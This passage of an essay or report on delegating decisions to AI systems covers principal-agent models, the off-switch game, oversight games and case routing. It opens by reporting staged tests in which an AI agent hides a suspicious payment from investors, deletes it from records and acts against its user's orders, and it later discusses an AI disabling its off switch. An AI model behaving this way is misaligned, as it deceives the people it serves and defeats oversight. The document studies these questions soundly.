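Another scenario from Lynch and colleagues shows how this could happen in a company. GPT-5.5 works on the laptop of Marcus, a fictional founder closing his start-up. In one run, it sent 11 investors a payout figure that the company's lawyer had not approved. It then left a suspicious $35,000 payment to Marcus out of a reply to an investor, and removed the payment from a financial record when he asked. It refused only when he asked it to rewrite the board minutes. In another run, it refused to send the payout figure. In a third, it sent the figure but later passed evidence to the lawyer and warned investors,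 although Marcus had told it to stop.

If the investors are the principal, Marcus is their agent, and the AI that obeyed him served his private aims. An owner who wants an AI to remove a manager's bias therefore has to control who instructs it. The AI that warned the investors served them better, but they could hardly rely on behaviour that differed so much from one run to the next.

### Fixed targets and open-ended instructions

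Much of the evidence that machines make better decisions than employees comes from narrow predictors, such as the hiring test and the bail algorithm. Their designers choose a fixed target, so alignment depends mostly on whether that target fits the principal's aims. A supplier who wants to grow can see that Credit2B's network predicts only late payment, and allow for this. He can also check the predictions against past payments. The network cannot act on its own or conceal what it did.

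A general-purpose AI with a written instruction has no fixed target of this kind. Its vendor's training influences how it fills the gaps in the instruction, and an update may change its behaviour. Good conduct in one job is therefore weaker evidence of how it will behave in the next.

A general-purpose AI can also do more damage. In the 2020 model, the AI's inferior answer is still worth a fraction ᾱ of the best one. An AI with access to a company's accounts or customers can cause an outright loss, which would make ᾱ negative. The table uses invented values of ᾱ to show how often the AI must choose well to match a manager with an α of 0.9 when both have an answer.

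| Value of the AI's bad choice, relative to a good one | Share of good choices needed | Trials without a bad choice needed to show this |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 83.3% | 17 |
| −2 | 96.7% | 89 |
| −20 | 99.5% | About 630 |

The last column assumes 95% confidence and trials that closely resemble the real work, which is hard to arrange for an AI that may face almost any task. A manager can also ruin a company, and the company should lower its estimate of α to account for this. Companies usually limit how much one employee can spend or sign for without approval. Similar limits on an AI would not make it better aligned, but they would reduce the harm its worst choices could do, so the company would need less evidence of good behaviour.

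## Deciding when the AI's aims are uncertain

A firm will rarely have run enough trials to be sure of an AI's aims, so it usually has to allocate authority while still uncertain. Aghion and Tirole, and later Dessein, assumed that the principal knows how far the agent's aims differ from hers. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues drop that assumption in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025).

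A principal deciding whether to delegate to an AI may be uncertain about its accuracy, alignment and reach. Accuracy is how close its beliefs are to the truth, and reach is the range of options and problems it can take on. She should delegate if she expects to do better by delegating, which can be true even when the AI's values differ from hers. People already hire financial advisers whose fees they would rather not pay, because the advice is worth more to them than the fees.

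### Trusting an AI with every decision

Herrmann and colleagues start with a principal who would let the AI make any decision at all. Suppose that it has her values and differs only in its beliefs. She then has to trust it totally. Whenever she learns that the AI expects something to be worth at least some amount t, she must expect it to be worth at least t as well. In symbols,

E_π[X | E(X) ≥ t] ≥ t

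for every quantity X and every t, where E is the AI's expectation and E_π is hers. According to Theorem 3.2, which Dorst and colleagues proved in 2021, she does at least as well by delegating every possible decision if and only if she totally trusts the AI.

An AI can be much more accurate than the principal and still fail this test. Suppose she knows only that half of all loan applicants repay. The AI gives each applicant either a 95% or a 5% chance of repaying, but she has found that only 85% of the 95% group do. If a loan earns 1 when the borrower repays and loses 9 when the borrower defaults, lending pays only when the chance of repayment is above 90%. The AI lends to the 95% group, expecting to earn 0.5 per loan, but loses 0.5 on average, while the principal would have refused everyone and lost nothing.

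Theorem 3.4 covers an AI whose values may differ too. Suppose the principal learns the AI's dispositions, the beliefs and values that determine its choices. If she would then prefer one act to another, the AI must prefer it as well. If the AI thinks one event more likely than another, she can't think it less likely. The AI may still know things she doesn't, because she compares preferences only after considering what she can infer about the world from its dispositions. Otherwise, they can disagree about almost nothing.

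Herrmann and colleagues assume that the principal and the AI both maximise expected value and update their beliefs as probability theory requires. They accept that AI systems built on neural networks may not behave this consistently. But they argue that if delegating everything to an ideal AI is this demanding, it can only be harder with an AI whose aims nobody can inspect.

### Why a narrow set of decisions demands less

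Few firms would give an AI every possible decision. To show how much easier it is to delegate a limited range, Herrmann and colleagues use a bet that costs x and pays $1 if it rains. The principal thinks rain is 50% likely. The AI will put the chance at either 60% or 40%, but she believes it is far too cautious, and that it always rains when the AI says 60% and never when it says 40%.

The table shows her average profit at three prices. The last column shows her profit when she sees the AI's estimate and then decides for herself.

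| Price of the bet | She decides alone | AI decides | She decides after seeing the AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.20 | $0.30 | $0.30 | $0.40 |
| $0.50 | $0 | $0.25 | $0.25 |
| $0.90 | $0 | $0 | $0.05 |

Whatever the price, she never does worse by letting the AI decide than by deciding alone. But they can still disagree. If the price is 90 cents and the AI's estimate is 60%, she would want to buy the bet once she knew the estimate, and the AI would refuse.

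That disagreement matters once the range of decisions grows. Suppose somebody offers the same 90-cent bet but calls it off unless the AI's estimate is 60%. The principal would accept, because she expects the bet to go ahead half the time and earn her 10 cents whenever it does. The AI would turn it down, so she should now decide alone. The proof of Theorem 3.4 relies on decisions like this one, which matter only when the AI has particular dispositions. The proof also assumes that the AI is certain of its own beliefs and values.

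The AI in this example shares the principal's values, so the bet shows only that different beliefs can be harmless in a narrow task. Herrmann, Chari and colleagues (2026) state this in the published version. Different values can be just as harmless, as with the loan officer whose extra caution did not change his decisions.

The last column also weakens the case for delegating. Herrmann and colleagues compare letting the AI decide with having the principal decide without its estimate, but a principal who can see the estimate and knows how to interpret it does at least as well by keeping the decision. Delegation then needs some other justification, such as speed, saving her time, or knowledge the AI can't pass on in a form she can use.

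### Comparing what each would achieve

If the principal delegates only some decisions, she needs to compare average results over the problems likely to come up. An example from Herrmann and colleagues shows how better information and uncertain aims can support opposite choices about delegation.

A project is equally likely to return −5, 3 or 8, and turning it down returns 0. A principal deciding alone always accepts and earns 2 on average. The AI can rule out one of the two returns the project does not have. If it shared her aims, it would refuse whenever the remaining possibilities were −5 and 3, and her average would rise to 2.33.

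The AI is equally likely to value every project 4 too highly or 3 too low, and the principal can't tell which. If it values them too highly, it accepts every project, and she can expect 2. If it values them too low, it accepts only when it has ruled out a payoff of −5, and she can expect 1.83. Delegating therefore gives her 1.92 on average, slightly less than the 2 she gets by deciding alone, because the AI's unreliable aims lower her payoff by 0.42 while its information adds only 0.33.

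Reach changes which problems come up. In another of their examples, the principal and the AI share the same beliefs and aims, but the AI can take on two more projects.

| Project | Possible returns, all equally likely | Average if accepted | Who can take it on |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −6, 3, 9 | 2.00 | Both |
| B | −8, −4, 12 | 0 | Both |
| C | −10, 2, 3 | −1.67 | Both |
| D | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.50 | Only the AI |
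| E | 5 | 5.00 | Only the AI |

The principal and the AI would both refuse project C. If each receives one project at random from those within reach, the principal averages 0.67 and the AI 1.90. She could therefore lose up to 1.23 to a fee or poorer alignment and still gain from delegating.

Herrmann and colleagues instead use a score to compare the principal and the AI. They add the losses from accepting projects that turn out badly to the returns missed by refusing projects that would have turned out well, then subtract the returns from good projects accepted. A lower score is better. The principal's losses and missed returns total 2.56 on average and her gains 2.67, for a score of −0.11. The AI's losses and missed returns total 1.53 on average and its gains 3.10, for a score of −1.57, so the principal should delegate.

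The score agrees with the average returns in this case, but it can mislead. Refusing project C misses a possible 2 or 3, which gives a score of 1.67. Accepting it also gives 1.67, although the principal would lose 1.67 on average. If the worst return were −9 instead of −10, accepting would score better than refusing, even though the project would lose 1.33 on average. The formula in effect counts a good outcome twice, as a gain when the decision-maker accepts and as a loss when he refuses. When both sides face the same problems, Herrmann and colleagues compare only the losses, which avoids this double counting. When the problems differ, a firm would do better to compare average returns directly.

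Greater reach can also count against an AI. Herrmann and colleagues mention sophisticated manipulation and high-stakes automated negotiations as options an AI might have that a person lacks. Suppose the AI can also take on a sixth project, which always costs the firm 20. An AI that refuses this project still averages 1.58, but one that accepts it averages −1.75, much worse than the principal's 0.67. If the firm can't tell which kind of AI it has, it can block access to the sixth project and return the average to 1.90.

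### An AI that leaves the final say to a person

An AI's uncertainty about its principal's aims can also make it safer. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models an AI that could act alone and examines when it would choose to let a person stop it.

The AI wants whatever the principal wants but isn't sure what that is. It can act without permission, do nothing, or propose the action and wait while a person either approves it or switches the AI off. Suppose the action is worth +10 to the principal with probability 0.7 and −10 with probability 0.3. Acting without permission is then worth 7 − 3 = 4 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0.

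If the AI waits for a person who always judges correctly, only the good action goes ahead, which is worth 7 on average. If he errs with probability ε, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth

0.7(1 − ε)10 − 0.3ε(10) = 7 − 10ε

Waiting is therefore better than acting when ε is below 0.3.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove in Theorem 1 that an AI never loses by deferring to a person who judges its proposed action perfectly and can switch it off. The AI gains if it thinks the action could be either good or bad, because the person's choice depends on which it is. Lightning could also switch the AI off, but the AI would have no reason to wait for it, because lightning is no more likely to strike when the action is bad.

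The AI's confidence limits how many mistakes it should tolerate from the person.

| AI's probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting for a perfect judge | Error rate at which waiting stops being better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 0.7 | 4 | 7 | 30% |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |

In this example, the AI should defer to a person only if that person errs less often than the AI would by acting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car has little doubt about what it should do, and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving, so he should not have an off switch.

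Unequal stakes change the limit. Let p be the probability that the action is good, G its value if good, and L its cost if bad. The person wrongly blocks a good action with probability r and wrongly approves a bad one with probability a. If the AI would otherwise act, waiting is better when

(1 − p)(1 − a)L > prG

The left side is the loss that the person prevents, and the right side is the gain he blocks. Suppose p is 0.99 and G is 10. If a bad action causes a loss of 10, the AI should wait only for a person who errs less than 1% of the time. If it causes a loss of 500, the AI should wait for anyone who errs less than about 34% of the time.

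A person may also judge more carefully when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues allow for this by making his probability of approval, π, rise smoothly with the action's value. If the AI's belief about that value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from waiting in Theorem 2 is

Δ = σ²E[π′] − |μ|Pr(C)

Here π′ is how much the probability of approval rises with the value of the action, and C is the event that the person reverses what the AI would have done on its own. The AI gains from waiting if it is very uncertain and the person's approval depends strongly on the action's value, but it loses if it has a clear best guess that the person often reverses for no good reason.

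### The right amount of doubt

A designer could try to get an AI to defer more by making it less certain of its own judgement about what the principal wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that this makes the AI less useful. An AI with no information about what the principal wants can't tell which action to propose, and it loses more of its usefulness when it has many actions to choose from.

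An AI's overconfidence can do more harm than its underconfidence. Suppose the person errs 10% of the time, and the AI puts the chance that an action is good at 95% when it is really 70%. The AI acts alone, and the principal gets 4 instead of the 6 she would have got if it had waited. If the AI instead believes the chance is 70% when it is really 95%, it waits, and she gets 8.5 instead of 9.

### Objections to the off-switch result

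The AI in the off-switch game has the same goal as the principal, and its only problem is that nobody has managed to tell it exactly what that goal is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare it to an employee with no conflict of interest. An AI with settled aims of its own would gain nothing by asking the principal. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats human override as a hindrance to an AI whatever its goal. It accepts the off-switch game as an exception only where the AI is suitably uncertain about its goal and can learn from the person's decisions.

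Even a well-meaning AI may have other ways to learn what the principal wants. If it could find out from her emails, for example, it might disable its off switch, read them, and then decide. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this as an important limitation.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) challenges the assumption that the AI can rely on the person's answer. In its example, an assistant called Rob is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is equally likely to be worth any amount to her between −10 and 90, so booking without asking is worth 40 on average. Asking first raises this to 40.5 if Alice's answer always reflects what she wants. But her answer could mislead him, because he might mishear her or she might be wrong about her own wishes. If the chance of this is more than about 1.2%, Rob does better to book without asking.

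The limit is so low because Rob has little to gain from heeding a refusal. Alice gains 45 on average from the booking if she would like the hotel, and loses only 5 if she would dislike it. If 2% of answers are misleading, there is still about a 16% chance after a refusal that she would like the hotel, which is enough for Rob to book it anyway.

The example also shows that learning from people differs from deferring to them. An AI that can hear people's answer and then choose freely never expects to do worse by listening, but it may ignore what it hears, whereas deferring means giving up that choice. A firm that counts how often its AI consults people could therefore be falsely reassured by a high count, because the AI may ask and then do what it had already planned.

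Neth objects more generally that once people's answers can mislead the AI, whether it defers depends on its initial beliefs about their preferences. Those beliefs may be as hard to specify correctly as the preferences themselves, and the off-switch game was supposed to spare designers that task. He also notes that an AI may sometimes prefer not to learn at all if it gives extra weight to worst cases or isn't certain that it will update its beliefs correctly.

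Rob's reasoning is harmless with a hotel, and Alice might even thank him. With an irreversible decision, a rare failure to defer can matter more than many successes. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) considers an off switch meant as a last resort, for an AI that its programmers think is malfunctioning. Such a switch shouldn't depend on the AI having flawless initial beliefs and a flawless goal, since those may be what has gone wrong. The paper proposes a small, separately verified module that can override the AI's actions, together with an AI that has no incentive to remove it. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the wider framework behind the off-switch game, in which an AI learns a person's aims from what he does.)

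Complete obedience has drawbacks too. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) finds that an AI with a perfect model of what a person wants can always do better than one that follows every order. But an AI whose model leaves out something the person cares about disobeys too often. An AI whose model includes irrelevant considerations is more obedient, so the paper recommends erring towards a more complex model. The type of AI it studies should nearly always obey a person's first order, so if the AI is about to refuse that order, its model is probably missing something.

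### When each side knows something different

In the original game, the person knows everything relevant that the AI knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) lets each side have private information while keeping their aims identical. If one side knows everything the other knows, it can decide alone with no loss. The decision is harder when each side knows something the other doesn't.

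In one of their examples, a person wants an AI to delete some files. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the AI knows whether the deletion code is old or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and the table shows what running the code is worth in each.

| | Old code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

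If the AI always waits for approval, the person should approve only on version 2.0, which gives an average of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the AI runs old code at once and asks only about modern code. An AI that shares the person's aims therefore sometimes acts without permission, even though the person is perfectly rational. If the AI could tell the person which code it had, he could decide every case himself and the average would be 2.

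Giving people more information can lead an AI to consult them less. Garber and colleagues describe a case with three versions of an operating system. When the person knows only the first digit of the version number, the AI should always ask. When the person knows the full number, the AI should ask about only one of the two types of code, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 1.33. A firm that trains its supervisors better might therefore see a well-aligned AI consult them less often. The number of consultations is a poor measure of safety without evidence on how the decisions turned out.

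### Repeated decisions and the cost of asking

Asking also takes up people's time. If the time for each request is worth 1 in the example with values of +10 and −10, the AI should wait only when the person errs less than 20% of the time. If that time is worth 3, the AI should never wait.

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) extends the problem to repeated decisions with such costs. At each step, the AI chooses whether to act or ask, while the person simultaneously chooses whether to trust it or prepare to check. The person can change the action only if the AI asks and the person has chosen to check. Overman and Bayati give conditions under which, if the AI gains by acting alone more often, the person is no worse off. One condition is that asking is a burden to the AI. Another is that, whenever one side alone changes its behaviour, a single shared measure changes by exactly as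 much as that side's payoff.

That second condition builds much of the alignment into the game. Overman and Bayati treat it as a specification that designers would meet by setting the penalties and costs. Their model concerns people who trust an AI too much or can't keep up with it, and doesn't cover an AI that works against them.

In a simple simulation by Overman and Bayati, an AI learned to ask a simulated person when it was near danger, and the person learned to check there. They avoided every safety violation, even though the person corrected the AI only by choosing at random among the safe moves. Overman and Bayati also tested the idea on tasks such as controlling a smart lock or making financial trades, where a vague instruction could lead to harm. Safety violations fell, but a language model played the human supervisor, so the result doesn't show that real supervisors would learn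 when to check.

### What an organisation would have to measure

A firm that compares average results, as Herrmann and colleagues propose, needs to know which problems its employee and the AI would each face, what each would choose, and how good the results would be. For a limited task, it doesn't need to know whether the AI's bad choices come from poor information or poor alignment, because it can count the resulting losses either way. The cause matters when the AI takes on new work, because its information may be different there while its values may stay the same.

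Reach is probably the hardest to measure. Records of an employee's past decisions don't cover problems that only an AI could create, so the firm would have to examine the AI's permissions and test it on the extra options they give it. Herrmann and colleagues suggest learning by trial and error whether the employee or the AI decides better, and their preliminary simulations usually settled on the better choice. They recommend this only for repeated decisions with low stakes, where a mistake wouldn't ruin the firm.

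To use the off-switch result, the firm needs to know the AI's actual success rate, the stakes, how much is lost by asking, and how often the person wrongly blocks good actions and wrongly approves bad ones. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) shows that the AI's choice depends on only five statistics, whatever its beliefs and whatever form the person's irrationality takes. The firm also has to test whether the AI waits for an answer and obeys it. Lynch and colleagues found covert interference in staged tests, which is a reason not to assume that it will.

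If the person with the final say is a manager rather than the principal, his wrong decisions include those he makes for his own benefit. The firm can estimate his error rates by mixing past cases with known outcomes into his work. Suppose that out of 1,000 proposals, 700 would each earn the firm 10 and 300 would each lose it 10. The manager blocks 80% of the bad ones and 15% of the good ones. This prevents losses of 2,400 and gives up gains of 1,050, so the AI should wait for his approval.

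These results would need regular updating. If the AI improves until 990 of its 1,000 proposals are good, a manager with the same error rates prevents losses of only 80 but blocks gains of 1,485. He may also check less carefully once he rarely sees a bad proposal. The firm would then do better to let the AI act alone, unless each bad proposal could cost it more than about 186.

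## Sharing authority between people and AI, and the legal limits

An organisation can divide authority between a manager and an AI by sending some cases to each, limiting how often the manager can override the AI, or giving the AI more or less weight as its results come in. If a decision seriously affects somebody's job or credit, the law may require a person to take part.

### Routing cases by the AI's confidence

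One simple rule is to let the AI decide the cases it is confident about and leave the rest to people. To set the boundary, the organisation has to know how well people do at each level of AI confidence. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) show in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* that, under one assumption, this is all it needs to know about them.

Their method covers questions with two possible answers, such as whether a statement is true. The AI gives a probability x that the statement is true. Its probabilities are calibrated, so 70% of the statements it rates at 70% really are true. If the AI decides, it is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is higher. V(x) is the probability that a person who has seen x gets the answer right. The person should decide when

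V(x) ≥ max(x, 1 − x)

and the AI should decide otherwise.

A low V(x) could come from carelessness, bias, ignorance or distrust of the AI. The organisation can set the boundary without knowing the cause, whereas Xu's calculations needed the loan officer's accuracy and his cut-off separately. This assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability the AI's message conveys, so a message meaning "50% or 90%, equally likely" must affect accuracy in the same way as "70%".

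Agarwal and colleagues measured V in July 2024 with 1,501 people in the United States, who each judged 30 statements drawn from Wikipedia. Participants saw the probability that OpenAI's GPT-4o gave of each statement being true, could search the web, and earned a bonus for each correct answer. They did better than the AI when it put the probability between 33% and 69%. At 50%, they were right 62% of the time. Outside that range, they would have been right more often if they had copied the AI.

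The researchers used these results to predict how five arrangements would perform, then tested the arrangements on 2,000 new participants.

| Arrangement | Predicted accuracy | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People decide everything without AI | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything and see one of three probability levels | 73.2% | 72.5% |
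| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest without AI | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest and see its probability | 75.1% | 74.9% |

The AI alone would have been right 73.3% of the time, and the best division of cases between people and the AI improved on that by 1.6 percentage points. Nearly all of the gain came from choosing who decided each case. Showing people the AI's probability on the cases left to them added 0.2 points, which could be due to chance.

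The findings for radiologists seem to be similar. Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023) quotes the abstract of an earlier study by Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz, which found that cases should usually go either to a radiologist or to the AI, and rarely to a radiologist with AI assistance. The reasons differ, though. On a scale where 1 is roughly the correct weight, the radiologists gave their own evidence 0.87 and the AI's 0.26, while the fact-checkers gave their own 1.6 and the AI's 0.8. Telling people to trust the AI more might therefore help the radiologists but would do little for the fact-checkers, whose main problem was overconfidence.

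These results are also relevant to the 2020 model, in which a better AI can reduce people's effort. People spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it as certainly true than when it gave a probability of 50%. But their own information became only slightly less accurate, so hiding the AI's probability would not have helped. They spent less than a minute on each statement and had no preferred answer. A manager who must spend an afternoon on each applicant might cut back on more valuable work.

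To measure V, an organisation needs cases with known answers, which a lender lacks for the applicants it refused.

### How the division changes as the AI improves

In an August 2026 revision, Agarwal and colleagues estimated the effect of replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model with web access. They kept the 2024 estimate of V and used a sample of 5,000 statements.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol |
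|---|---|---|
| Accuracy if the AI decides everything | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| Accuracy if people decide everything and see the AI's probability | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| Accuracy with the best division of cases | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of cases that people should decide | 45.5% | 13.9% |

People would still decide about one case in seven, but the gain over the AI alone would shrink from 2.3 points to 0.4. Each additional right answer would require about 35 human judgements, or about 27 minutes of work at the participants' average of 47 seconds per statement. This may be worthwhile for a medical diagnosis but not for a routine invoice.

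Requiring people to decide everything would slightly improve on the AI alone with GPT-4o, but it would lower accuracy by 3.4 points with GPT-5.6 Sol.

The comparison included no new participants, so it depends on people responding to the newer AI's probabilities as they did to the older one's. Some of the newer AI's apparent errors may also not be errors. The researchers checked 20 of them and found that the answer counted as correct was wrong or ambiguous in 12.

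### A limited number of overrides

An organisation can give someone a fixed number of overrides and let that person choose which cases to use them on, rather than choosing the cases itself. In *Budgeting Discretion*, Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026) work out how the person should use the overrides.

In their model, a caseworker repeatedly assigns a single place in a housing programme to one of two households. The standing rule gives the place to the household that is worse off, but the other one might benefit more from it. The caseworker can see how much an override would gain and may use only k of them in the t decisions that remain. Let W(t, k) be the total gain he can expect from that budget. He should override when the gain is at least

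W(t − 1, k) − W(t − 1, k − 1)

which is the value of keeping the override for later.

Suppose overriding a decision brings no gain in half of all cases, and in the rest brings a gain of anywhere from 0 to 10 with equal probability. Someone with one override and two decisions left should use it now if the gain is at least 2.5. That minimum rises to 3.9 with three decisions left and 7.2 with ten.

Pokharel and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of distributions, how often the caseworker overrides depends on the shape of the distribution of gains and not on its scale. In one service, half the cases might offer a gain of 11 and the rest none. In another, 40% might offer a gain of 1, 10% a gain of 51, and the rest none. The average gain is 5.5 in both, so with one override and two decisions left, the minimum gain that justifies overriding now is also 5.5. The caseworker would override on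 the current case half the time in the first service and a tenth of the time in the second. Multiplying every gain by a thousand would change neither rate. A low override rate may therefore mean that he is waiting for a rare emergency, so a manager can't take it as proof that he has nothing to add.

Records from homelessness services in St. Louis fit parts of the model. Caseworkers departed from the usual assignment more often when places had recently opened up, on Mondays, and early in the fiscal year. Staffing and intake schedules could explain the timing. The researchers inferred the usual assignment rule from past decisions, so the data do not show whether caseworkers were spending an official budget or whether departing from the rule helped anyone.

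The model assumes that the caseworker measures gains correctly and wants what the organisation wants. An overconfident recruiter would use his overrides on the applicants he misjudged most confidently, and a manager with a favourite would save an override for that person. The override budget limits the damage in both cases, but it does not improve the overrides that are still made.

The housing example also raises the question of whose aims count. If the authority's real aim is to help the neediest household, an override in favour of the household that would benefit most departs from that aim. Pokharel and colleagues note that official policy often aims to help the neediest, while supervisors judge caseworkers by whether they help those who would benefit most.

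### Authority for people with a good record

An organisation could also let people override the AI only if their past overrides have turned out well. This would suit a court where only a skilled minority of judges improve on the algorithm, if the court could identify those judges.

Showing that an officer's overrides improve on the AI's decisions is difficult because it takes many cases. Suppose his overrides are better 60% of the time. He would need about 190 overrides with known results to have an 80% chance of showing, at the usual 5% significance level, that he does better than a coin toss. At one override a week, that would take more than three and a half years. If 100 officers with no skill took the same test, two or three would pass by luck.

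Selecting people also helps only if they differ in ways that affect the results. Agarwal and colleagues could predict which participants would be more accurate from their early answers, effort and understanding of the instructions. But dividing the cases based on these differences would hardly have improved overall accuracy.

New employees have no track record. They could write down what they would have decided while the AI decides, but they would have less reason to investigate properly. Allowing them a small number of overrides, and more if their results are good, would give them some real decisions. The Chinese lender made its officers' results count in a milder way, by rating them partly on defaults.

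### Testing whether discretion uses real knowledge

Advisers' discretion seems to have helped students at Georgia State University. In a randomised trial that began in 2016, 520 students received intensive advising supported by an algorithm that flagged those at risk, and 517 received the usual advising. The first group's grade average was 0.16 points higher after four years, and its graduation rate was 7 percentage points higher after six.

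In *Discretion in the Loop*, Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) studied an algorithm that identified students who might need help. Advisers decided what to suggest, such as a different timetable, a talk with an instructor or career counselling. The researchers examined whether the advisers' choices drew on information that the algorithm lacked.

Researchers compared students who looked alike in the data available to an algorithm. If advisers had relied only on those data and their advice had no effect, knowing which students received a particular type of help would not improve predictions of how they did. It did improve predictions for five types of help, which made up about two thirds of all the help advisers gave. The advisers' notes showed that they had considered money problems, career goals and personal circumstances.

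A positive result is necessary for this kind of expertise but does not prove it. The help may have worked equally well for everyone, and then the advisers would have needed no special knowledge to choose who got it. Testing 20 types of help would also produce about one such result by chance. Schechtman and colleagues show that observational data alone cannot settle the question, so a university would have to assign some help at random.

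The trial tested the whole programme, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from discretion. Georgia State was also the only one of the trial's 11 institutions with significant benefits. Still, having a machine find the students and a person work out what they need avoids some of the conflict over overrides. For example, an adviser who learns that a student has lost a job doesn't have to prove that the algorithm was wrong.

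### Widening and withdrawing the AI's authority

The arrangements so far fix the AI's authority in advance. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* proposes a rule that adjusts it at every decision. The organisation acts on a weighted average of the AI's recommendation and that of an existing process it has already validated:

action = α × AI's recommendation + (1 − α) × existing recommendation

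If the AI would invest 60% of a fund in shares, the existing process would invest 40%, and α is 0.25, the fund invests 45%. The organisation chooses α to maximise expected returns minus several penalties, taking later decisions into account. It pays a penalty for financial risk, for departing from the existing process, for intervening, and for trusting the AI when conditions are uncertain. That last penalty is proportional to α times a measure called Belief-at-Risk:

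Belief-at-Risk = H(1 + D)C

H is how uncertain the organisation is about current conditions, D is how sharply its beliefs have just changed, and C is the expected loss. The AI gets less weight as Belief-at-Risk rises and more as its evidence improves.

The paper tests the rule on simulated investments, with 500 runs for each type of AI. The table gives average annual growth.

| Type of AI | Existing process | AI alone | Adaptive rule |
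|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 2.0% | −0.4% | 1.3% |
| Fails during use | 5.3% | −2.5% | 5.6% |
| Improving | 4.1% | 7.5% | 5.0% |
| Very good | 4.7% | 8.9% | 6.1% |

The rule cut the worst fall in the investment's value from about 35% to 12.5% with an AI that failed during use, but it captured only a third of the available gain with a very good AI.

The adaptive rule also did better than five simpler rules when the AI was unstable, improving or very good. However, the score used in that comparison included penalties like those the adaptive rule was designed to minimise. On risk-adjusted investment returns, its average rank was the same as for a rule of trusting the AI whenever it reported high confidence.

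A weakness of Belief-at-Risk is that it can fall as the organisation becomes more certain of a crisis, because its parts are multiplied together. Suppose a crisis would cost 10 and normal conditions nothing. If the organisation's belief in a crisis jumps from 10% to 50%, Belief-at-Risk reaches about 7.6. If the belief then rises to 99%, it drops to about 1.3, because little uncertainty is left. The other penalties would then have to restrain the AI. The measure also uses the AI's own probabilities without checking them, so an AI that is confidently wrong can lower it. The organisation would need a separate record of how the AI's past predictions turned out.

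The existing process need not be a person, though a firm could use its manager's decision. Averaging that decision with the AI's works only for amounts, such as a credit limit, and not for yes-or-no choices, such as whether to hire an applicant. As the AI's weight approaches 1, the manager has less reason to investigate, so the manager's decisions may become a worse fallback while the rule appears to be working well.

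### The cost of checking

All these arrangements need someone to check whether decisions were good. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* argues that this checking will become the main limit on what organisations gain from AI. Computing keeps making tasks cheaper to automate, but checking the results takes human time and experience, which are much harder to increase.

The paper sorts tasks by the cost of automating them and the cost of checking the results. Tasks are safe to hand over to AI when both costs are low. They are dangerous to hand over when automation is cheap but checking is too expensive, because a firm can profit from using AI on them while other people bear the hidden risk.

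Suppose an AI decides 360 cases a day and marks 36 as uncertain. It errs on 30% of the uncertain cases and 3% of the others. One employee has time to check 36 cases a day and catches 90% of the errors in the cases she checks. If she checks the uncertain ones, she catches about 10 errors a day and about 11 go uncaught. If the AI's work then grows tenfold and the firm hires nobody else, she still catches about 10, but about 195 go uncaught.

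A better AI can offset this growth. In the fact-checking estimates, replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol reduced the share of cases that people should decide by more than two thirds, so the total human workload would rise only if the number of cases more than tripled. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* is theoretical and does not measure which is growing faster.

A second AI could check the first, but the two may share blind spots, which would create false confidence. According to the paper, human checkers are also likely to become scarcer, because firms are automating the junior work through which people used to become experts.

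*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, suggests allocating limited human attention by sorting tasks according to how easily someone can verify the result, whether it can be undone, and how much harm a failure would cause. A draft email needs little supervision because the user can delete it, while sending an email or making a financial trade needs more. The paper also applies the management idea of span of control, the number of subordinates one manager can supervise well, to the number of AI systems one person can oversee without too much fatigue or error. It does not estimate that number, which would differ from job to job.

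### Does required oversight work?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies that require a person to oversee an algorithm, and argued that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them. He also argued that an official who can point to human oversight may adopt a faulty algorithm that he would otherwise have had to reject, and may then blame the front-line worker when it fails. Green would make agencies show in advance that an algorithm is appropriate and that evidence supports the planned oversight, and then submit both for public review.

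Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, summarise mixed evidence on whether people improve on algorithms' recommendations. In one study, people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations. In Kentucky, judges' departures from recommended bail terms were harsher on Black defendants than on comparable white defendants. But child-protection workers in Allegheny County reduced the racial gap in decisions to investigate from 20% under the algorithm alone to 9%. Child-welfare hotline workers in another study were less likely to follow a risk score when it was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

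Lee and colleagues also ran an experiment with 19,545 applications to a selective American university. They built two models that were similarly accurate but put more than 70% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking. For each application, admissions officers saw the score from one model, chosen at random. Applicants whose officers saw the more favourable of their two scores were not meaningfully more likely to be admitted.

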